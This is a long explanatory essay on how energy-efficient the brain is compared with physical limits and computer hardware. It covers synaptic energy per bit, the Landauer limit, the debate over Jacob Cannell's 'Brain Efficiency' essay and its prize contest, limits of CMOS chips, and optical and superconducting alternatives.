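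The team separated the part of each cell's response that followed the light from the part that was random noise. They then calculated the information rate using Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which says that a channel can carry up to log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *S*/*N*) bits a second for each hertz of bandwidth, where *S* is the power of the signal and *N* the power of the noise. They also estimated the flow of ions through each cell's membrane and the energy, in ATP, needed to pump the ions back. Dividing this energy by the information gave the energy used per bit.

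A single chemical synapse used about 10,000 ATP molecules per bit. Whole photoreceptors, the neurons they feed, and neurons that signal with spikes each used between 1 million and 10 million. That is about 0.9 femtojoules per bit at the synapse (a femtojoule is a millionth of a nanojoule) and roughly 90 to 900 in the whole cell. One ATP molecule supplies about 29 times the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, so even the synapse uses nearly 300,000 times that limit per bit.

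Shannon's formula helps explain why the synapse uses so much less energy per bit. When several noisy synapses carry the same signal and a neuron adds them up, the signal-to-noise ratio (*S*/*N*) grows in proportion to the number of synapses, but the information grows only logarithmically. Going from 1 bit to 3 bits means raising *S*/*N* from 1 to 7, which takes seven times as many synapses and so seven times the energy. Many weak channels that carry different signals therefore use less energy per bit than one strong channel. The brain's reliance on huge numbers of slow, noisy parts fits this principle.

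High performance also takes extra energy. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* (Niven, Anderson and Laughlin, 2007) compared the same type of photoreceptor in four species of fly. Within one cell, the energy used per bit fell as the light grew brighter, because about 20% of the cell's maximum energy use is fixed and continues even in the dark. Between species, however, the cells with the highest information rates used more energy per bit. The flesh fly's photoreceptors reached about 1,000 bits a second and used more energy per bit than the fruit fly's, which reached about 200.

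Neurons that need very precise timing show the same pattern. Certain cells in the hearing system must detect differences of a small fraction of a millisecond between a sound's arrival at one ear and the other. They use very large membrane currents, which stop an input from lingering. *Function and energy consumption constrain neuronal biophysics in a canonical computation* estimates that one such cell uses 6.2 billion ATP molecules a second to process its inputs, compared with about 1.4 billion for a typical cortical neuron.

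Kurzweil treated slow signalling as a sign that the brain is generally inefficient. These comparisons instead suggest that slow signalling saves energy, since evolution can build faster neurons but they use more. Yanagida and colleagues go further, calling the slowness of biology "an active strategy". Their evidence comes from a muscle protein that waits for a rare, useful jolt among about 3,000 random ones, and they haven't shown that neurons benefit from slowness in the same way.

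### Energy per synaptic event

To compare the whole brain with a machine, we need the energy it uses for each synaptic event. Olin-Ammentorp gets this by dividing the brain's power by the number of events a second:

energy per event = power / (average firing rate × number of synapses)

If the brain uses 20 watts and has 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, and its neurons average 0.7 spikes a second, it spends 286 femtojoules per spike at each synapse. With 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the figure is 29 femtojoules. The estimates differ tenfold because nobody has counted all the synapses in a human brain. Researchers count them in small samples and scale up, although the density differs between regions and people.

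The firing rate adds at least as much uncertainty. We can see this by repeating the calculation with Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes a second and then with Quanta Magazine's average of 4.

| Average firing rate | With 10<sup>14</sup> synapses | With 10<sup>15</sup> synapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 spikes a second | 1,250 femtojoules | 125 femtojoules |
| 0.7 spikes a second | 286 femtojoules | 29 femtojoules |
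| 4 spikes a second | 50 femtojoules | 5 femtojoules |

The extremes are unlikely, because Lennie's rate applies only to the cortex and his own energy estimates show that the human cortex couldn't sustain 4 spikes a second. An independent check also supports the lower half of Olin-Ammentorp's range. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides the measured glucose use of primate cortex by its density of synapses and gets 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per synapse per second. At 0.7 events a second, each event would use about 20 to 34 femtojoules of energy from ATP.

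These figures are all averages that spread the brain's upkeep over its synaptic events. One additional event uses less energy. Lennie's figure of 2.4 billion ATP molecules per spike, divided among 17,500 synapses, gives about 137,000 molecules, or 12 femtojoules, per synapse. The average is better for comparing a brain with a whole computer, since both totals include overheads, while the energy used by an additional event is a better guide to how well a synapse works.

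At the least favourable end of Olin-Ammentorp's range, 286 femtojoules per event, a brain performs 3.5 trillion synaptic events per joule. He compared this with the arithmetic of 170 chips built for AI and found that most managed fewer operations per joule, though some that use low-precision numbers came close or did better. The comparison is rough, because a synaptic event and a multiplication are not the same work, but it does not support the idea that the brain is thousands or millions of times less efficient than electronics.

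### Why evolution might leave waste

One good reason to still expect some waste is the limited choice of materials, which Kurzweil emphasised. A cell can't grow a copper wire, so it sends signals by letting ions leak through a membrane and then pumps them back. Every centimetre of axon needs its own channels and pumps, and the pumping uses energy again with every spike.

Another reason is Kurzweil's earlier explanation that evolution can't scrap a design and start again. Each small change has to leave an animal that can survive and breed, so a lineage may have no path to a better layout if the halfway stages would be worse than what it already has. Animals can therefore inherit a design that suited an ancestor with different needs.

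A brain also has to build itself from a few cells, keep working while it grows and replace its own parts for decades. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, measured some of the energy this takes by blocking one upkeep task at a time in slices of young rat brain and seeing how much oxygen use fell. Rebuilding the two main kinds of protein scaffolding inside cells accounted for 25% and 22% of oxygen use, and making fats for membranes accounted for 18%. A finished chip does none of this, although manufacturing it took a lot of energy.

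A brain that develops quickly may also use more energy in the long term. In a computer model described in *Limited synapse overproduction can speed development*, neurons that settled into their final wiring sooner fired more and used more energy afterwards. A young animal that has to escape predators may still do better with a brain that matures early, even if that brain is less efficient.

That example also shows that evolution selects brains for helping animals survive and reproduce, which does not guarantee that they use the least energy per calculation, let alone per theorem. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) stress that brains evolved together with the bodies they control, so that a fly's visual system suits the way the fly moves and an owl's hearing suits the shape of its head. A circuit that saves energy in its own animal could be a poor choice for a machine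 that does mathematics.

But selection for survival also worked against waste, because food was often scarce. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey points out in Quanta Magazine that the extra 5% of energy the brain uses for focused work adds up to a whole day's brain energy over 20 days. Animals that could save that much without losing anything important would have had an advantage. Finding out how much waste remains therefore requires studying actual brains.

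### The backwards retina

The vertebrate retina is the most famous example of a supposedly bad inherited layout. Its light-sensitive cells sit at the back, facing away from the light, so light must pass through several layers of neurons and blood vessels to reach them. The axons that carry the signals start on the inner side and have to leave through a hole in the retina, which creates a blind spot in each eye. The octopus separately evolved a similar eye with the light-sensitive cells at the front and the nerve fibres leaving from behind, so it has no blind spot.

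Evolutionary history can explain this arrangement. The vertebrate retina grows out of the developing brain, from a sheet of tissue that folds in on itself and leaves the light-sensitive cells pointing away from the incoming light. Once such eyes existed, reversing the retina would have required changing many steps of development at once.

Biologists who defend the layout reply that it keeps photoreceptors close to the tissue that supports them. Photoreceptors use a great deal of energy and constantly replace their light-sensitive parts. In vertebrates they rest against a layer of cells that recycles the worn-out material, with a rich blood supply just behind it. If the retina faced the other way, this opaque tissue would either block the light or have to sit farther from the photoreceptors. The neural layers in front are nearly transparent, and at the centre of human vision they are pushed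 aside so that light reaches the photoreceptors directly. In 2007 Kristian Franze and colleagues found that long supporting cells in the guinea pig's retina guide light through the tissue much as optical fibres do.

The layers in front do useful work too. Zador and colleagues note that the retina detects edges and motion and compresses its output by orders of magnitude before sending it to the brain. Sending signals uses so much energy that processing the image inside the eye probably saves far more than the awkward layout wastes. An octopus eye leaves most of this processing to the brain.

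The blind spot still seems to be a flaw, though a small one, because each eye covers the other's blind spot. The benefits of the retina's layout don't show that the layout evolved because of them. The retina is good evidence that evolution keeps old layouts and works around them, but it gives little reason to think that doing so wastes much energy.

### Cheaper neurons in birds

Birds provide a more direct test. Crows and parrots solve problems that challenge apes, using brains that weigh only a few grams but are very densely packed with neurons. In *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022) asked how such small animals can supply so many neurons with energy.

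The researchers injected 10 pigeons with a radioactive form of glucose and tracked it with a scanner, according to Scientific American. The scans and blood samples showed how much glucose each gram of brain used. Using the number of neurons per gram from a 2016 paper, the team calculated that each pigeon neuron used about a third as much glucose as a mammalian neuron.

*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* finds that glucose use per neuron varies by only about 40% across six species of rodents and primates. This consistency makes the comparison between mammals and birds more meaningful. Mammals seem to share a standard rate of energy use per neuron, and birds seem to have a lower one.

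Birds and mammals build neurons from the same kinds of protein, so materials alone can't explain the gap in energy use. Some of it probably comes from bird neurons being smaller, which means less membrane to keep charged and shorter distances for signals to travel. *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (Ruhr-Universität Bochum, 2022) reports that the researchers expected smaller neurons to save some energy, but not this much. Benke's *Bird Neurons Use Three Times Less Glucose Than Mammalian Neurons* reports that they don't yet know the exact mechanism.

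A neuron that uses less energy isn't necessarily more efficient, though. The study measured glucose per neuron, not per bit, per synaptic event or per problem solved. If a pigeon's neuron has a third as many synapses as a mammal's, it may do about a third of the work. The neuron counts also came from different birds than the glucose measurements. The result makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that mammalian brains use up to three times more energy than they need to, a factor far smaller than a million.

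*The Natural Variation of a Neural Code* compares the same motion-sensing neuron in blowflies and flesh flies. The blowfly's neuron carried 20% more information but fired about 45% more often, so each spike carried less. This may be wasteful, or the blowfly may be using extra energy to get better vision because of the way it flies.

### Where evolution has economised

The strongest evidence of economy comes from the spike. To raise its membrane voltage, a neuron has to let in charge equal to the membrane's capacitance times the change in voltage. Lennie's average neuron has 100 millimetres of axon about 0.3 micrometres thick. With a typical capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre and a change of 100 millivolts, a spike needs at least 590 million sodium ions, and pumping them out takes about 200 million ATP molecules.

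Lennie's budget allows about 800 million for the axon, four times the minimum. The factor of four comes from the squid's axon, where potassium starts to leave while sodium is still coming in. The two currents partly cancel, and the neuron has to pump both kinds of ion back. In 2009 Henrik Alle and colleagues measured the currents in thin axons from the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory, and found much less overlap. Only about 25% more sodium enters than the theoretical minimum, according to the review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*.

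Putting the new figure into Lennie's energy budget cuts the axon's estimated energy use to about 250 million ATP molecules. This raises the firing rate the budget can sustain from 0.16 to only a little over 0.2 spikes a second, because the synapses use more energy than the axon. Other kinds of neuron may also be less efficient than the ones Alle's team studied.

Neurons save more energy by firing rarely. Suppose a neuron either fires once or stays silent in each 5-millisecond slot. If it fires in half the slots, or 100 times a second, each slot carries 1 bit, which is 2 bits per spike. If it fires in 2% of them, or 4 times a second, each slot carries only 0.14 bits, but each spike carries about 7. A rare spike is less predictable, so it can carry more information. Real neurons fall short of these upper limits, but they still convey more information per spike when they fire rarely.

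However, a neuron uses energy to maintain its resting voltage whether it fires or not, so the most energy-efficient firing rate is low but not zero. Padamsey estimates that a neuron would transmit the most information at about 250 spikes a second, but the most per ATP molecule at under 10. The average rate of 4 is close to the energy-efficient end of this range. Lennie cites similar calculations in which the most energy-efficient code keeps between 1% and 4% of neurons active. By his own energy budget, the whole cortex couldn't keep even 3% of its neurons active at once, which he thinks is one reason why people have to direct their attention to one thing at the expense of others.

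Synapses often fail to transmit, which looks wasteful but saves energy. Quanta Magazine reports that a spike causes a synapse to release transmitter only about 20% of the time. A neuron that receives thousands of inputs, many of them similar, loses fairly little when some don't arrive, and it saves the energy each missing input would have used. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes calculations in which the low release rate maximises information per unit of energy.

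The same paper describes an experiment on the strong synapses that pass signals from the eye to the thalamus, a relay station on the way to the cortex. Making the currents there larger than normal increased the information they carried, but making them either larger or smaller reduced the information carried per unit of energy. Unreliable synapses may also help with learning. In *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, a simulated network with such synapses used less energy to recognise objects and was better at learning new things without forgetting old ones.

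The brain's wiring is also economical, though not perfectly. Jamadar and colleagues note that most connections in the brain are local and that the long ones, which use more energy, are few. The review *Towards principles of brain network organization and function* (2024) also cites a study in which Marcus Kaiser and Claus Hilgetag (2006) used a computer program to rearrange the parts while keeping every connection. This shortened the total wiring between areas of the macaque cortex by 32% and that of a small worm's nervous system by 48%.

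The brain seems to use this extra wiring, a third or more of the total, to make signalling faster. When Kaiser and Hilgetag rewired the networks with only the shortest possible links, signals had to pass through more steps to get from one part to another. Neurons are so slow that extra steps add a serious delay, so the longer connections are a sensible use of wire for an animal that has to react quickly.

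Jamadar and colleagues warn that work on how evolution balances energy against function rests largely on models. This weakens much of the evidence above, because a researcher who can choose what the brain is supposed to maximise can often find some quantity that it maximises. The sodium measurements and the experiments on the eye's synapses are more convincing, because they compare real cells with alternatives that could have turned out better.

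### The best biological design and the best possible design

Even if all the evidence for economy is right and no animal could evolve a more efficient brain, a more efficient design might still be possible. Living cells can build only some of the designs that physics allows, so the lowest energy use among all physical designs must be equal to or lower than the lowest among biological ones. Evolution is also limited to the biological designs it can reach by small steps from earlier animals.

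Levy and Calvert calculated that a neuron would get the most bits per joule if it needed about 2,000 synaptic inputs to fire. A separate estimate from biological data gave about 2,500, so by that measure the cortex is close to the best it can do. Yet they also found that a neuron's computation uses about 100 million times more energy per bit than the simplest physical ideal. The two results are compatible because the first calculation optimises only the number of inputs to a neuron, while the second compares the neuron with a perfect device limited only by physics.

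Similarly, the minimum energy for a spike is the least needed to charge a membrane of a particular size by 100 millivolts. We can't infer from it whether charging a membrane is a good way to send a message. A thinner axon would need less charge, but it would carry signals more slowly, and if it were too thin, the random opening of a few channels could set off false spikes. An engineer who used metal or light instead of sodium would face neither problem.

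An engineered system would have other energy demands, and they could be just as large. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives one estimate that a modern chip can add two numbers using about 20 femtojoules but may use 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much, to fetch them from memory. That fetch would use more than six times the energy Lennie estimated for a whole spike, including its delivery to thousands of synapses.

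## Physical limits and the energy cost of speed

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that any computer, evolved or engineered, must release when it erases a bit.

### The least heat from erasing a bit

A box that holds a single gas molecule and has a removable wall down the middle can store one bit. The bit is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right. Erasing the bit means making sure the molecule ends up in the left half, whichever side it started on. One way is to remove the wall and slowly push a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half.

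The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing takes work. One molecule in a volume *V* exerts a pressure of *kT*/*V*. Adding up the work as the box shrinks to half its size gives

work = ∫ (*kT* / *V*) d*V* = *kT* ln 2

The box stays at the same temperature, so the molecule has no more energy at the end than at the start. All the work therefore leaves the box as heat.

The same minimum applies to any kind of memory. An unknown bit can be in two states and an erased bit in only one, so erasing halves the number of possible arrangements and lowers the memory's entropy by *k* ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy can't fall. The surroundings must gain at least as much as the memory loses, which requires at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to

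1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules

In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested Landauer's limit by erasing a bit stored in the position of a microscopic bead. As they erased it more slowly, the heat released fell towards the limit but not below it.

The limit applies only to operations that destroy information. Moving a bit has no such minimum energy, and neither does a calculation that could be run backwards from its result to its inputs.

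### Millions of erasures per synaptic event

The brain uses roughly 29 to 286 femtojoules per synaptic event. This is about 10 million to 100 million times the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information.

A synaptic event does more than erase one bit, so the brain doesn't necessarily waste all but a ten-millionth of its energy. The synapse weights a signal by its own strength and may change that strength. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 forum post, puts the minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers at less than that of 16 bit erasures. If a synaptic event is equivalent to one such multiplication, it still uses at least 600,000 times the minimum energy.

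The physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes close to the limit, according to *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), interview notes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. For example, he said, living systems use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to send about 5 bits.

### A preprint that puts the brain almost at the limit

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. From simulations of small clusters of neurons, they estimated that the brain uses only 1.26 times the Landauer limit, which makes it 79% efficient. They assumed up to 6.24 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and 128 erased bits per operation, so the minimum power is

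6.24 × 10<sup>18</sup> × 128 × 3.0 × 10<sup>−21</sup> ≈ 2.4 watts

They compared this with 3 watts instead of the brain's full 15 to 20, because they attributed the rest to body heat and general upkeep. Using 20 watts would raise the ratio from 1.26 to about 8.4.

The two estimates disagree mostly because they count different numbers of bits. Ma and Guo's figures imply 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures a second. If the brain has 70 trillion to 700 trillion synaptic events a second, each event would have to erase 1.1 million to 11 million bits. Multiplying that range by 8.4 gives the earlier figure of roughly 10 million to 100 million minimal erasures per event, so the estimates differ only in how many bits they count and which watts they include.

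A synapse is unlikely to process a million bits each time a spike arrives. Ma and Guo based their total on an estimate of the brain's memory, 7.48 × 10<sup>18</sup> bytes, and their formula in effect assumes that the brain processes all of it about 20 times a second. The memory estimate depends on the number of different moments at which a neuron could fire. For some small clusters, they allowed those moments to be as close together as the Planck time, about 5 × 10<sup>−44</sup> seconds, although noise shifts the timing of real spikes by far more than that. Their more conservative memory estimate is about 900 times smaller, and with it the same formula gives a ratio of more than 1,000 instead of 1.26.

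Ma and Guo also took the closeness to the limit as evidence that their estimate of computing power is reasonable. But staying within a physical maximum shows only that the estimate isn't impossible. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that using Landauer's principle to bound the brain's computation is a little like using the world's population to bound the number of fraudulent votes in a US election. He still found such bounds useful for countering the view that we have no idea how much the brain computes.

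### Cannell's case for a much tighter limit

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell compares the brain with a tighter limit than Landauer's. He considers only conventional computers, which lose a bit's energy as heat whenever the bit changes, as chips and neurons both do. He concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best such a machine could do at its size.

The essay mattered to people worried about an intelligence explosion because Yudkowsky had put the gap at a factor of about a million. In April 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was impressed by the essay but couldn't judge the physics, posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. The contest attracted more than 100 technical comments, including detailed objections to each of Cannell's main premises.

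**Reliable switching.** Cannell's first premise is that a useful switch needs far more energy than *kT* ln 2. Random thermal motion can flip a switch by accident, with a probability of roughly

error rate ≈ e<sup>−*E*/*kT*</sup>

where *E* is the height of the energy barrier between its two states. At room temperature, a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts fails about once in 50 tries, and one of 1 electronvolt about once in 60 million billion. (An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10<sup>−19</sup> joules.) A chip makes so many switches a second that it needs something like the second barrier, which is about 56 times the Landauer limit.

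*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objects that a high barrier doesn't have to mean a high energy loss. A machine could in principle recover most of the energy it used to hold a bit and release only *kT* ln 2, however reliable the bit was. Cannell replied that conventional computers don't recover this energy, and that he had never meant to include machines that might. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. With that qualification, the premise seems sound, but it applies only to conventional computers, and thermodynamics allows engineers to build other kinds.

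The second premise is that signalling over wires uses most of the energy. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron at these energies, and assumes that each tile must use as much energy as a switch to pass on a bit. That gives about 100 femtojoules per bit for every millimetre of wire, or 10 with low voltages and elaborate error correction. Real chips use similar amounts. At 100 femtojoules, about a billion metres of axons and dendrites carrying 10 bits a second would use roughly 1 watt.

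How close a spike comes to the Landauer limit depends heavily on the choice of tile. *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989), which Cannell cites, estimates that a spike uses about 5 × 10<sup>−15</sup> joules to travel one millimetre along a myelinated axon. This is less than twice the limit per nanometre, but 1.7 million times the limit if we count the spike as one bit that has moved a millimetre.

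Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, rejected the tile model in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). If the voltage at one end of a short wire rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the whole wire rises at almost the same time. No part of the wire has to copy a bit from the part before it, so Landauer's argument doesn't apply to each nanometre of wire.

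*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces a calculation by a contestant, spxtr, that tests Cannell's bound on a commercial thick coaxial cable. A 1-watt signal loses more than 90% of its power as heat over 100 metres of the cable. The remaining signal is still far stronger than the thermal noise, so by Shannon's formula it can carry about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is therefore about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lowest figure.

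This example shows that Cannell's figure is not a law of physics for metal wires, but not that chips could easily do as well, since nobody could wire a chip with a cable more than two centimetres thick. Byrnes gives a different reason why real chips come close to Cannell's figure. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, whereas a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out clearly from the noise in a wire. Engineers use the higher voltage for both transistors and wires, and because the loss grows with the square of the voltage, the wires lose roughly 500,000 times more energy than necessary.

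Cannell's third premise is that a synapse must move many charged particles to weight a signal accurately. If about *N* particles cross at random, the number varies by about √*N* from one event to the next, so the synapse can distinguish only about √*N* levels. Eight bits of precision requires 256 levels, and so about 65,000 particles. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000 and assumes 0.1 electronvolts for each, or about 1.6 femtojoules per event. With 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> events a second, the brain's synapses would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

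Adding the wires gives a minimum of 1 to 2 watts. Cannell takes the brain's power to be 10 watts, which gives his factor of ten.

The result depends heavily on the assumed precision, since each extra bit takes four times as many particles. Cannell cites measurements that put the average synapse in the hippocampus at around 5 bits, which would need only about 1,000 particles. But he argues that the average energy depends mostly on the minority of more precise synapses, and that artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn well.

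Each synaptic event moves thousands of transmitter molecules and ions, which the cell then has to pump back. Yudkowsky doubted that the synapse needs to work this way. Cannell answered that one event does several jobs at once, including reading a stored strength, multiplying by it and often updating it. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't explain why those jobs needed a 10,000-fold redundancy of molecules.

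I think Yudkowsky's point holds for machines in general, because engineers don't have to multiply using large numbers of particles. The minimum energy for an 8-bit digital multiplication is about 0.3 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog version. Cannell objects that a practical digital multiplier needs thousands of switches and the wires between them, which could cancel much of that advantage. His estimate may therefore be reasonable for analog devices that work like synapses, but it doesn't establish the least energy needed to do a synapse's job.

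### The result of the contest

In July 2023, Gietelink Oldenziel announced Byrnes, spxtr, Ege Erdil and DaemonicSigil as the four winners. Each received $150, and Cannell paid part of the money. Erdil had first suggested testing the wire bound on a real cable, and DaemonicSigil had calculated the time and energy needed to erase a bit.

The prizes rewarded new and substantial technical arguments, but the organiser who judged them called himself a layman, so the result isn't equivalent to peer review. Still, Gietelink Oldenziel had been sympathetic enough to give a talk on Cannell's ideas, and the debate made him much more sceptical. He decided that the tile model was probably invalid, but still thought many of Cannell's points about the trade-offs in designing brains and computers were sensible.

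### How far ordinary chips could improve

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how energy-efficient conventional chips can become. These chips use CMOS, the standard way of building processors from transistors. The estimate adds up the energy used to switch transistors and charge wires, and the energy lost to current that leaks through transistors even when they are idle.

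They assumed that switching one transistor uses 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−18</sup> joules and that a simple 4-bit operation switches 30 to 3,000 transistors. The lower count comes from the smallest known multiplier circuits, in which only about a tenth of the transistors switch at a time. The higher count allows for control circuits, which take up much of any real chip. Multiplying the two ranges gives best and worst cases more than 3,000 times apart.

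The central estimate of the limit on chips' energy efficiency, including losses from wires and leakage, is 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of 2023. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, as it has for graphics processors, chips would reach that limit in about 21 years.

Each operation at the limit would use about 0.2 femtojoules, compared with 29 to 286 for a synaptic event. If one 4-bit operation could replace one synaptic event, a chip could eventually do the brain's work with 140 to 1,300 times less energy. But fetching data could still use far more energy than the arithmetic, as it does on today's chips. Ho and colleagues put the energy for reading one bit from main memory on these chips at about 5,000 femtojoules.

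By this estimate, the brain is probably not close to the best that any conventional machine could do. But the estimate gives little reason to expect a millionfold improvement unless engineers move away from CMOS or find methods that need far fewer operations.

### Why a faster brain needs more power

Cannell argues that the brain is slow because speed would use too much power. If each synaptic event uses a fixed amount of energy, a circuit that handles a thousand times as many events a second needs a thousand times the power. He starts with a brain that uses 10 watts and whose neurons can fire up to 1,000 times a second, then imagines running an electronic copy with equally efficient synapses at increasing speeds.

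| Peak rate | Speed compared with a brain | Power | Heat per square centimetre | Energy for one second's worth of human thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilohertz | 1 | 10 watts | 0.1 watts | 10 joules |
| 1 megahertz | 1,000 | 10 kilowatts | 100 watts | 10 joules |
| 1 gigahertz | 1 million | 10 megawatts | 100,000 watts | 10 joules |

The last column follows from Cannell's assumption. The gigahertz copy uses a million times the power but finishes each thought in a millionth of the time, so it uses the same energy per thought. In this simple model, extra speed makes the machine harder to power and cool but no less efficient.

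Real chips lose some efficiency as they speed up, because faster switching requires a higher voltage. By a standard approximation, a transistor's top speed is proportional to (*V* − *V*<sub>t</sub>)<sup>2</sup>/*V*, where *V* is the supply voltage and *V*<sub>t</sub> is the voltage at which the transistor starts to conduct. If *V*<sub>t</sub> is 0.5 volts, raising the supply from 0.7 to 1 volt makes the transistor about four times faster but doubles the energy per switch. Cannell calculates that transistors could still run in the megahertz range at the brain's very low voltages, so low voltage alone can't explain why neurons are so slow.

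Cannell argues that running slowly lets the brain have more memory for the same power. The brain's roughly 200 trillion synapses both store information and compute with it. A gigahertz circuit using the same 10 watts could run only a millionth as many, about 200 million. He thinks the large, slow network is more useful to an animal, because the animal has to store what it learns. He estimates that a person takes in about 10<sup>15</sup> bits over a lifetime, after compression, and that the synapses can hold about the same amount.

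If Cannell is right, the brain's design suits an animal with a fixed food supply. His argument still allows an artificial brain or a superintelligence to think vastly faster than a person. He says that a superintelligence on conventional hardware could not think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware at the same clock rate.

### Whether heat would stop it

Cannell calculates that 10 megawatts leaving a brain-sized surface would heat it well above the temperature of the sun, using the formula for an object that loses heat only by radiation. Critics replied that brains and chips don't cool that way, because blood carries heat away from the brain and air or liquid carries it away from a chip.

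A cooling system would need to warm about 48 litres of water a second by 50 degrees to remove 10 megawatts. A building could manage that flow, but pushing it through something the size of a head would be extremely difficult. Cannell said he had meant the radiation figure only as a starting point, and that correcting it would hardly affect his main conclusions.

Engineers could also spread the machine out, but signals would then take longer to travel between its parts. A machine ten metres across would need more than 60 nanoseconds to send a signal from one side to the other. If it had to do so at every step, it would be limited to about 15 million steps a second, which is well below a gigahertz but still 15,000 times the brain's peak rate.

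### Machines don't have to live on 20 watts

One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compared brains to birds. Birds fly a long way on few calories, but an aeroplane can cross an ocean much faster by burning fuel that birds can't use. Similarly, the brain's energy budget reflects how hard it was for our ancestors to find food, whereas a computer can cheaply draw hundreds of watts from a wall socket.

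Cannell accepted much of this. He estimated that each of the 1,000 brain-sized agents sharing his 1,000 graphics processors would use about 1 kilowatt, which is 100 times the brain's power by his figures. He put the cost of power and cooling at about $2,000 a year per agent, far below most salaries in rich countries. Renting the hardware would cost more, perhaps $5,000 to $20,000 a year. He maintained that energy would still limit how many agents the world could run.

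Energy looks even less important for the fast machine. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 10 megawatts costs about $8.8 million a year. The gigahertz brain would do a million years of thinking in that time, so the electricity would cost less than $9 per year of thought. Hardware 100 times less efficient than the brain would raise that to about $880 and require a gigawatt, as much as a large power station produces. The main obstacle is that nobody can yet build hardware that combines the brain's memory, parallelism and efficiency with a gigahertz clock.

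### Better methods could avoid the limit

All these estimates assume that the machine must do roughly the same work as the brain. Cannell explicitly left out the efficiency of the methods people learn, and granted that the brain is probably very inefficient at recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers. Another commenter suggested that some method might process images with far fewer operations but take 1,000 steps in a row. Evolution would never have found it, because neurons are too slow to run it in a useful time.

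Calculating a sine shows how such a tradeoff could work. A circuit that must produce a result within two clock cycles needs an enormous table of precomputed values, while one with 200 cycles can use a short formula and almost no memory. Cannell replied that parallel methods often use less energy in practice, because they keep data next to the circuits that use it. This is a good reason to expect brain-like designs to do well at vision, but it doesn't rule out better methods for other tasks.

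The same problem affects attempts to measure how much the brain computes. *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes four ways to estimate the computing power a machine would need. One is to estimate what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. A comment on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* notes that Carlsmith was careful to treat this as the computing power a simulation needs, not the amount of useful computation the brain performs. If much of what a synapse does only compensates for noisy cells, even an efficient simulation of the brain could use far more computation than thinking requires.

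### Optical, superconducting and reversible hardware

Cannell's limit could also fail if engineers switch to unconventional computer designs. The designs he and his critics discussed reduce different losses, and each had some working hardware by 2025.

**Optical links** send data as light, which loses very little energy in transit. They use most of their energy converting between electrical and optical signals. Cannell cites a device that used about 5,000 femtojoules per bit for this conversion. A wire that loses 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre uses the same amount over 5 centimetres, so light saves energy only over longer distances. The wavelength of light is also about 1,000 times that of the electrons in a wire, which makes optical parts too large to replace most of the wires on a chip. Byrnes knew of no plan that would let optics replace even 90% of total wire length.

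Optical links between chips are more practical, and in March 2025 Nvidia announced network switches with the converters built in beside the switching chip. Using light for the calculation itself has been less efficient. In 2025 Lightmatter described in *Nature* a processor that did 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or about 1,200 femtojoules per operation, which is well above the energy of a synaptic event.

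**Superconducting circuits** carry current without resistance, but only when extremely cold. In 2020 Christopher Ayala and colleagues at Yokohama National University reported a simple 4-bit processor that ran at 4.2 kelvin. Its switches used about 1.4 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per operation, half the Landauer limit at room temperature.

That doesn't break any physical law, because the limit falls with temperature, and at 4.2 kelvin it is about 35 times lower than the energy the switches used. But a refrigerator must then move the heat back to room temperature. Even a perfect one would use enough energy to cancel the whole reduction in the limit, and real ones use about 1,000 joules for every joule they remove at 4.2 kelvin. Including refrigeration, each operation uses about 500 times the room-temperature limit, which is still very low for a switch. Scaling up is the hard part, because the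 processor had only about 20,000 switching junctions, while a large conventional chip has tens of billions of transistors, and superconducting memory takes up a lot of space.

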